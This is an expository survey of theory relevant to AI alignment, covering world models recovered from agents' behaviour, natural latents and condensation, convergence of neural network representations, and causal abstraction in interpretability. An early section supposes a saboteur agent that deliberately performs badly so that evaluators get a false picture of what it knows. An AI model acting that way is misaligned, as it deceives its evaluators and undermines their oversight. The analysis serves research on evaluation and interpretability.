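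The tasks also determine how similar two agents must be. Nayebi calls a memory minimal if it keeps only the distinctions that the tasks require. If two agents have minimal memories and their regret on the same tasks approaches zero, there is an exact translation between their memory states, at least for the situations that the tasks cover. In the parcel example, one robot might store "left" or "right" as a single digit, while another spreads the same fact across a million numbers. The translation can be arbitrarily complex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could find or understand it, or that the agents share recognisable concepts. Real agents may also store a great deal that their tasks never required, which the theorem doesn't cover.

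### What a recovered model is worth for safety

Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, even in areas that the agents understand better than we do. Their method needs no access to the agent's internals. It could also help to rule out ignorance as an excuse. If an agent reliably achieves long goals that depend on what happens when someone switches off an alarm, it must contain information about what happens then.

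The theorem does not show whether the agent wants the alarm on or off. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues infer the world model from behaviour and a goal, so they must already know the goal. A loyal assistant and a patient saboteur could give identical answers to every question about the door. The theorem also does not show whether the agent uses the information in the world model to plan.

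A saboteur could deliberately press the wrong buttons to give a false picture of what it knows, which is worse than staying silent about its goals. This wouldn't contradict the theorems, because they apply only to agents with low regret and the saboteur's regret is high. But an evaluator would need independent evidence of the agent's competence. Gathering this evidence directly would mean watching the robot attempt the goals, and anyone who watches 100 pushes can count how often the door opens without using the procedure. The procedure is valuable mainly when success on tasks we can check gives us good reason to trust the agent on tasks we can't, and the theorems don't provide that reason.

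The recovered model also leaves some counterfactuals undetermined. Nayebi's proof amounts to comparing two machines, each with two buttons and a lamp. On the first machine, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button someone presses. On the second, the coin toss decides which button works. Either button lights the lamp half the time on both machines, so their world models are identical. But if someone presses button A and the lamp lights, button B would also have lit it on the first machine and not on the second. Whether an action did harm usually depends on what would have happened otherwise, so even a perfect model of what actions cause may not settle it.

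### Do present AI systems meet the assumptions?

Current AI agents don't fit some of the assumptions well. A language model working on the internet sees only part of its environment, often chooses its words partly at random, and deals with websites and people that change from week to week. Nayebi's results apply despite hidden information and randomness, but they still require low regret on a particular set of bets, and ordinary success at writing software doesn't show that an agent meets this requirement.

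Two other assumptions are less obvious. The first is that the goals require the agent to commit itself at its first move, before it has tried the door. An agent that could push the door a few times first might do very well with no prior knowledge of it, and real tasks often allow this. A language-model agent can read the documentation, run a test and look at the error message. Its success might then show that it is good at finding things out, not that it had an accurate model from the start.

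The theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires that the agent can always return to an earlier state, because it must be able to attempt the same action repeatedly. This is reasonable for opening a sticky door, but not for deleting the only copy of a database or releasing a pathogen. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible actions, where a safety assessor would most like to know whether an agent understands the consequences.

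## When will two different minds share the same abstractions?

A capable agent may have to contain a model of its world, but people can use that model only if they can find their own concepts in it. Two models can make exactly the same predictions using different concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a toy dataset that shows how easily this happens. A coin toss picks a page's topic, animals or tools. Each word on the page is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools.

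Suppose Alice and Bob each learn to predict pages of two words. In Alice's model, the topic comes first and both words depend on it. In Bob's model, the first word is equally likely to be any of four possible words, and the second is one of the two words that can appear with it. The two models give every pair of words the same probability, such as one in eight for "cat, dog" and zero for "cat, saw", so no test of their predictions could tell them apart. But Bob's model has no variable for the topic. If Alice asks him to write only about animals, nothing in his model obviously corresponds to her request.

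The same thing could happen if Bob were an AI and Alice wanted something more important than a page about animals. This generalises the diamond problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised, in which someone has to find the carbon atoms in a machine's unfamiliar model of physics.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth argues that the world limits which concepts are worth having. He describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A car's position and speed matter to the traffic a mile down the road, but the arrangement of atoms in its engine doesn't. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, such summaries are usually small, most human concepts are of this kind, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

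Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, explains its appeal using a box of gas. Someone who knew the starting state of every molecule precisely enough, and had enough computing power, could predict the velocity of one particular molecule much later. Anyone who falls short of that can do no better than a standard statistical distribution that depends on the average energy of the gas. Being somewhat cleverer doesn't help, so even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are at least a little like energy in this respect.

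Word learning provides some everyday evidence for the hypothesis. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could mean before they hear it. But all babies have human brains, so this is only weak evidence that an AI would do the same.

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, whatever concepts Bob uses. They treat concepts as latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The topic is a latent variable in Alice's model.

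Their theory measures uncertainty with entropy, which Conant and Ashby used to measure how varied an outcome is. In bits, it is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions someone needs to ask to find out a value. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has only 0.08 bits. Each word in the toy data has two bits, since it is equally likely to be any of four. The conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains, on average, once someone knows $X$:

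$$H(\Lambda \mid X) = -\sum_{x,\,\lambda} P(x,\lambda)\,\log_2 P(\lambda \mid x)$$

Seeing the word "cat" leaves no uncertainty about the topic and one bit about the other word.

Now divide the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between them if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

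It is *redundant* if either part is enough to reveal it:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

A natural latent meets both conditions. The topic is a natural latent because each word reveals it and the words have nothing else in common. Bob's latent variable, the first word, mediates but isn't redundant, since the second word leaves a bit of uncertainty about it. A latent variable can also be redundant without mediating. If the animal pages were about either pets or farm animals, each word would still reveal whether the page was about animals or tools. But knowing that the page was about animals would not make the words independent, because if one word named a pet, the other would be more likely to name a pet too.

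### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent variable $\Lambda$ that mediates between the parts determines every latent variable $\Lambda'$ that is redundant across them. Once we fix the value of $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent. We can still read $\Lambda'$ from either part, and the two readings always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $\Lambda'$ must be fixed too.

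Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version with errors. If $\varepsilon_{med}$ measures how far $\Lambda$ is from mediating perfectly, and $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that either part leaves, then:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's model contains enough information to work out the topic, provided his latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two words. Bob uses the first word as his latent variable, and it does determine the topic. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two concepts carry the same information.

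Their second theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the first part of the data, $X_1$, as his latent variable, because knowing $X_1$ trivially accounts for any connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's latent whichever he uses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Her concept, like his, was already required to mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it is a natural latent.

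The argument requires much less of Bob than of Alice, so an AI in Bob's position could use very strange concepts and the theorem would still guarantee that they determine the human one. However, the human concept has to be visible in both parts of the data, and much of what people care about isn't. Video of a patient signing a form doesn't show whether the patient understood it. Like Nayebi's result about translating between two agents' memories, the theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

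### A coin and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. The majority result is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first.

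To find the error, we need the uncertainty about the first majority that remains after seeing the second batch, which is about 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 3 percentage points, so the first majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 3 points of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and in those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

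The theorem limits the uncertainty about the first majority, for someone who knows the coin's bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, roughly a third of that limit. If Alice thinks about majorities and Bob thinks about biases, Bob's concept nearly always determines Alice's.

Temperature is closer to the scientific concepts that the theory aims to explain. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions each contain so many molecules that measuring either one gives a very precise temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Collisions have scrambled everything else, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. Any model that explains how the two regions are related must contain enough information to work out the temperature,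 even if it represents the gas in a way physicists wouldn't recognise.

### What the theorems assume

The guarantee is useful only if a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact one requires a fact that each part reveals with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Suppose two neighbours each carry an umbrella on half of all days, and make the same choice on 80 per cent of days. Their choices share 0.28 bits of information, but all four combinations happen, so neither choice reveals anything about the other with certainty, and there is no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect approximate ones in gases, in repeated rolls of a biased die, and in systems where some properties persist while everything else gets scrambled, but they don't prove that the world is mostly like this.

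Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. One flip of Carol's coin reveals very little about its bias, while a batch of 1,000 reveals a lot, so the bias is close to redundant across batches but not across single flips. The choice of division also matters for the gas. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay that criticises the natural abstraction hypothesis, argues that physicists must make substantive choices to get from molecules to temperature. It accepts the theorems but denies that they show the resulting concepts are independent of the observer.

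Finally, Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to the two parts of the data, though they may disagree about everything else. Approximate agreement isn't enough. Wentworth and Lorell found cases where two agents' predictions are extremely close by a standard measure, yet their natural latents carry quite different information. Requiring exact agreement is awkward for AI safety, since much of an advanced AI's value would come from predicting some things better than people do.

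### A conjecture that took sixteen months

Carol's coin also shows why the theory needs a looser definition. Even 1,000 flips don't reveal the tenth decimal place of the bias, so the exact bias fails the redundancy condition badly. Wentworth and Lorell originally worked with "stochastic" natural latents, whose redundancy condition is weaker. Once someone has seen one part of the data, the other part must reveal almost nothing more about the latent variable. This definition covers more cases but gives weaker guarantees, partly because a stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of irrelevant random noise. Wentworth and Lorell called an earlier paper based on it "mediocre" when they announced *Natural Latents*.

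They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one (one determined by the data) also exists, with errors not much larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. That August they announced their own proof, in which the deterministic latent's errors are at most nine times the stochastic one's.

The proof depended on a result they had published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They replaced the latent variable with a new one drawn at random using only one part of the data, and argued that the replacement was nearly as redundant as the original. To show this, they shrank all the errors towards zero and then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are almost the same.

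In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this step was invalid because shrinking the errors also shrank the probabilities. For example, if two models assign an event probabilities of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, shrinking these to one in a million and two in a million still leaves the second twice the first, so the approximation never becomes accurate. They also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later found others in which it could grow without limit.

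Both pairs had seen computer results that contradicted the claim and had blamed numerical errors. One of the two people who found the flaw spent a full day looking for a bug before doubting the proof, in which every step had seemed right. Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The flaw didn't affect the two theorems in *Natural Latents*, which don't use the failed result, and it didn't disprove the conjecture. Gillen and Harwood kept finding deterministic latents whose errors were at most about twice those of the stochastic ones.

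Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with leading language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two finite sets of observations, it shows that some deterministic latent satisfies:

$$\text{total deterministic error} \;\le\; 1771 \times \text{total stochastic error}$$

The stochastic error can be that of any latent variable. Another researcher, who had already written out the conjecture in Lean without AI, confirmed that the new proof established that version too. Within weeks, others working with AI models reduced the constant from 1,771 to 96 and extended the result to more than two sets of observations. The constant cannot go below about 1.95.

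AI models settled a question that several people had failed to answer for over a year, but the proof gives little insight. Lorell thought it too ugly to write out in prose and is still looking for one that people can understand. The constant is also too large to be of much use. For Carol's coin, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the improved theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. But a "latent" that ignores the coin has an error of only 3.9 bits, because that is all the information the two batches share. A constant close to 2 would make the guarantee informative.

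### Condensation

A single natural latent is a poor model of how people think, because concepts come in systems, with some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. To explain it, *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) uses the example of an imaginary information desk, where the answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

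Ordinary compression is meant to make the whole collection as small as possible, but the result is often a jumble that the clerk would have to unpack to answer any question. Condensation instead favours putting shared information in a separate notebook. If two subjects both use differential equations and the equations are copied into both notebooks, the clerk has to carry them twice whenever a visitor asks about both subjects.

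Kirchner's toy data make the scoring clear. With three words on the page, we can store each word separately, or we can store the topic once with a label for all three words and then add one bit for each word. We could also make a mistake and label the topic as relevant only to the second and third words, so that the first word's notebook has to contain the topic as well. The table gives the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

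| Question | Fewest possible | Words stored separately | Topic labelled correctly | Topic labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First and second words | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second and third words | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the correctly labelled topic achieves the minimum for every question. Eisenstat proved that if two systems of notebooks both achieve this minimum, their concepts correspond. Each notebook in one system, read together with the more general notebooks above it, contains the same information as the matching group in the other. If both systems come close to the minimum, they correspond approximately.

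*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem. A natural latent becomes the notebook labelled with every question, and whatever is left over goes into separate notebooks. Condensation can also describe data with several levels. In one of the paper's examples, points form four clusters, which form two groups, and the best system has separate latent variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share.

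Demski points out that not all data can be condensed well. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights if the results match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but no two of them share any information. A shared notebook would therefore require more reading to answer a single question, while separate notebooks would contain three bits in total when two would be enough. The theory also ignores the time it takes to work out an answer from the notebooks.

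*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) uses sums of rolls of biased dice as its main example of data that condense almost perfectly. Eisenstat describes this example as somewhat artificial and is still looking for realistic ones. He expects ordinary visual scenes to be harder, since a tree's overall shape and the shape of one branch may be too close in scale to separate cleanly, so he suggests starting with simpler models from physics that have structure at every scale.

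Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the scoring to a language model, GPT-2 small, by comparing ways of splitting the model's internal activity into features. On the opening words of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are rarely active, scored better than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Random features scored worst. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored best, because the sparse autoencoder used up its features on individual words. The score therefore measures how well a set of features fits the data. Kirchner didn't test the central prediction that two good systems will contain the same concepts.

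### What the critics objected to

In 2023, Soares, who shared Wentworth's aim, strongly criticised his earlier theorems. He objected that the main one worked only for an infinite collection of variables, whereas "there are only finitely many windows". The later theorems in *Natural Latents* address this objection because they need only two observations, and they bound the error, measured in bits.

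Soares also objected that Wentworth's mathematics assumed the most important thing, that some small summary captures everything relevant about a window. He accepted that useful results follow from this assumption, but he wanted to know when such summaries exist and why. The new theory still doesn't explain this. It defines natural latents exactly but leaves open which parts of the world have them.

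He also suspected that an object like a window has many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which of them it notices. The first theorem partly addresses this worry. A latent variable that fully accounts for the connection between two observations must determine every fact that is redundant across them, so a mind that uses one must have that information. But it might store the information in an inconvenient form and never use it.

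In a longer review, which Soares considered better than his own, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems described structure in the world without showing that any mind would learn it, and that Wentworth had done few experiments. *Natural Latents* includes two minds in its mathematics, but gives only an informal argument that they will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that must cope with missing information has a reason to keep track of it. This argument is plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether real systems behave this way.

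### Do neural networks converge?

The best-known evidence comes from comparing neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. One test uses a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption. The more of those captions belong to those pictures, the more alike the two models are. Huh and colleagues found that larger models were more alike.

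Part of that trend came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. Networks with more dimensions have more ways to match by chance. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers from two models. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between deeper models will tend to score higher by chance alone.

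Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, then measuring how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. The previously reported convergence in the overall structure of the representations largely disappeared. Different models' representations still matched significantly in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

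Even this agreement may depend on how many items there are to choose from. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that as the collection grows, vision and language models both get better at finding similar items but don't become more alike. Given a picture of a car, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both answers are reasonable, but they reflect different criteria for similarity. In a small collection with only one other car, the models would have had to agree.

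Others accept the convergence but attribute it to what the models learn from. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that the mathematics behind the hypothesis shows models converging on a record of which things occur together in the data, and that this record need not be a model of reality. *An Ontology of Representations* adds that all the data come through human instruments and choices about what to record. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that overlap in the data and tasks used to train different models is a cause of the convergence.

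Astronomy provides a partial test because it goes beyond photographs of everyday objects. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on images and spectra of galaxies, and found that larger models generally agreed more about which galaxies were similar. This doesn't rule out the shared-data explanation, since people built the telescopes and chose where to point them. But it would be surprising if human choices accounted for all of the agreement.

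Convergence also seems to depend on how much a model has to compress what it learns. In a comment under *An Ontology of Representations*, one researcher described training the same kind of network on two collections of text. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy in training when the collection was small enough to memorise, but what it learned didn't help with new texts. With a collection too large to memorise, accuracy fell to 43 per cent, but the network sorted unseen novels into coherent groups. These are one person's informal results, but they fit Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that limited capacity pushes a mind towards natural latents.

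The shared-data explanation is less damaging to natural latents than to the Platonic hypothesis, because the theorems only guarantee agreement between minds that predict the same data. It may even be encouraging for language models, which learn from human writing, where human concepts leave traces almost everywhere. It is less encouraging for an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments or from sensors unlike ours. Two networks can also place the same pictures close together without sharing any natural latent. To find out whether they share one, researchers would have to test a particular concept for mediation and redundancy.

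## When is a simple account of a neural network faithful to it?

A concept can be readable in a network's internal activity without the network ever using it. Causal abstraction, one of the two main formal theories of abstraction alongside natural latents, addresses whether the network uses it. The theory counts a simple causal model of a system as faithful to a more detailed one if interventions on the simple model have the same results as the matching interventions on the detailed one. Neural networks suit this theory well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set every number inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Researchers still lack a description of the network that is short enough for people to understand and isn't just a plausible story.

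### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a small network takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their total. We might guess that it adds $x$ and $y$ to get a sum $S$, then adds $z$. Correct answers cannot confirm this, because a network that added $y$ and $z$ first would give the same answers.

To test the guess we have to look inside. Say the network copies the digits into three neurons, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and adds those up to get its output. The theory needs two maps. One, $\tau$, translates states of the network into states of the simple model. Here it sets $S = a + b$ and leaves the inputs and the output as they are. The other, $\omega$, translates interventions, so that forcing $a$ to be 4 and $b$ to be 5 becomes forcing $S$ to be 9. The simple model $\mathcal{H}$ is faithful to the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ translates:

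$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)})$$

"Solve" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. On the left we intervene on the network and then simplify the result. On the right we simplify first and then intervene.

Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the network normally outputs 6. If we force $a$ to 4 and $b$ to 5, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Forcing $S$ to 9 in the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the two outputs agree. Forcing $a$ to 9 and $b$ to 0 corresponds to the same intervention on $S$, so it must also produce 12, and it does. If the network gave different outputs for 4 + 5 and 9 + 0, $S$ would leave out something that affects the output, and the equation would fail.

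Now suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one holding $x$ and the other $y + z$. The digits 1, 2, 3 and the digits 1, 3, 2 both produce the hidden values 1 and 5, but $S$, the sum of the first two digits, is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. No map can therefore recover $S$ from the hidden state. The simple model is the wrong account of how this network computes its answers, even though it predicts all of them correctly.

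### Making the definition stricter

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version of this condition, called an exact transformation, but gave no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also describes an odd case in which a simple model meets the condition even though it has lost one of the system's causal relationships.

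In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) responded with a series of stricter definitions. The last, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables, as $S$ has $a$ and $b$. Beckers and Halpern expected it to help with explainable AI, where the only causal model available is often too complicated to understand.

In real networks, one neuron often helps represent several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore let researchers redescribe the network's activity in new coordinates, without losing any information, and then group those coordinates. In one of their examples, two neurons store two binary inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron matches either input, but rotating the axes back gives one coordinate for each input. Allowing changes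 of coordinates makes the theory far more useful for neural networks, but researchers have to decide which changes to allow.

### Swapping states between runs

Researchers usually test an account with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, record its internal state at some location, and paste that state into a run on another input. The simple model predicts what the output should then be. For example, if they paste the state for $S$ from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

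A single swap is weak evidence for an account, because a network that works differently can give the same output. In the network that adds the last two digits first, pasting in 5 + 6 = 11 also gives 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the state from a run on 4, 5, 9 instead distinguishes the two accounts, since one predicts 12 and the other 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs where the network's output matches the prediction. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports an account on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

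In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried this on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT, an early language model, got 88.5 per cent right on the test, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3 per cent. The simple model worked through the sentences phrase by phrase, and one of its variables was the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases.

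No location gave the predicted answer on every swap. So Geiger, Lu and colleagues took 1,000 examples, tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every variable, they found a sizeable set for BERT and a much smaller one for the BiLSTM. This is decent evidence that BERT had partly learned the phrase-by-phrase method, but only for the examples in those sets.

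Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity, could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested. But swaps that changed this relation had the right effect on the answer at only a few locations, so most of what the probes found was probably information that BERT held but did not use in this way.

Searching neuron by neuron can miss concepts that are spread across a layer. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns a rotation instead. It rotates the internal states from both runs, swaps some coordinates, rotates back and continues the run. Training adjusts the rotation so that the swaps give the predicted outputs, without changing the network's weights.

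The method found perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two things are equal and the other whether one word entails another. Closer inspection showed that the entailment variable, unlike the equality variable, broke down into information about which words the network had seen. A perfect score therefore does not rule out a more mundane mechanism. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

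### When the map does the work

Nothing in the definition requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that any network that performs a task can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
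- Two different inputs never produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under the second assumption, each internal state identifies the whole input, so a complicated enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. Swapping a variable's value can create a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map can send that combination to whichever internal state makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network only to produce the output.

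This result does not apply to the network that stores $x$ and $y + z$, because that network stores the same values for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Larger networks seem to discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that, before training, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) almost certainly gives every input a distinct internal state, if we ignore rounding.

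They then tried to learn such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Using flexible non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, they got over 80 per cent with an untrained network, where guessing would score about 50.

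The non-linear maps also hid a difference between layers that rotations had shown. In the trained network for the equality task, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network kept its intermediate results. The non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training does not always find it. For an algorithm that copies the first input and does everything else in one step, the learned maps never did much better than guessing on new data. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but scored no more than 55 per cent on 1.28 million. So "any algorithm" overstates what happens in practice. The failures matter because they affected the kind of algorithm that researchers would actually propose.

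The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already raised this problem when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many people expected causal and counterfactual requirements to block such arguments. Causal abstraction includes those requirements, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that they are not enough if the map is unrestricted. The rolling rock that maximises a made-up utility function is a similar case, since its apparent goal comes entirely from the description.

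### Testing a map on new names

One reply is that a good map should also work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The maps that scored perfectly on untrained models were tested on new sentences, but those sentences reused names from the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on entirely different names, they could no longer find one that worked for an untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained version, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well.

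This is the most encouraging result for causal abstraction in the dispute, because the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not. But it comes from one task and one model size. It also shows that ordinary held-out data can be too easy a test, and the theory doesn't specify how different the new data must be.

### Allowing only linear maps

The more common reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along straight lines. Linear maps gave more sensible results in the experiment with names, where their accuracy rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own ability as it trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have been learning some of the task.

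Some concepts also don't seem to lie along straight directions. Researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Researchers could miss these if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow curved maps, they have no principled limit on how complex those maps can be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had already argued for years about how complex a probe should be and had not settled on a rule.

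Even linear maps can mislead, as another version of the adding network shows. Suppose it has two hidden neurons. The first holds the total, $x + y + z$, which is copied to the output, and the second holds $x + y - z$, which has no effect on the output. Half the sum of the two neurons is $x + y$, and half their difference is $z$, so we can use these as new coordinates.

On the input 1, 2, 3, the neurons hold 6 and 0, and both new coordinates are 3. We replace the first coordinate with 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons now hold 12 and 6, and the output is 12, as the account with an intermediate sum predicts. Every other swap also gives the output the account predicts. Yet this network adds all three digits at once, and deleting the second neuron would not change any of its answers.

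Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found the same problem in real language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that merely tells inputs apart with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The researchers began with a rule that neither English speakers nor their model, Pythia-1b, follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They still found a map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the other verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, though the researchers proved that these can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

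The other case could easily be mistaken for a discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, does the same, then replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for such a variable and failed to find one. A search using the slightly richer map found one that controlled the answer as predicted.

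Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two directions they had found using the map. Llama's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama hardly needs this "carry" to add, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Checking the geometry led to the same conclusion. Subject-verb number agreement is a genuine feature, and a swap would move sentences into regions that ordinary sentences already occupied. But for the carry and the gender rule, the direction that distinguished inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

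Not everyone accepts that such combinations are illegitimate. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to a similar objection in 2024, arguing that an intervention is not unfaithful just because it uses directions that the rest of the network ignores. That seems fair in general, but it is hard to extend to the rule about "is" and "are", which the model does not follow at all.

### What the definition leaves open

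The equation for causal abstraction is exact, and researchers can test it on real networks, but it puts no condition on the maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any circuit is a perfectly faithful account of itself, which explains nothing. A complicated enough map also makes a network fit an algorithm it never learned. A useful account has to be simpler than the network without hiding the missing complexity in the map, and the definition provides no way to measure the complexity of the account or the map.

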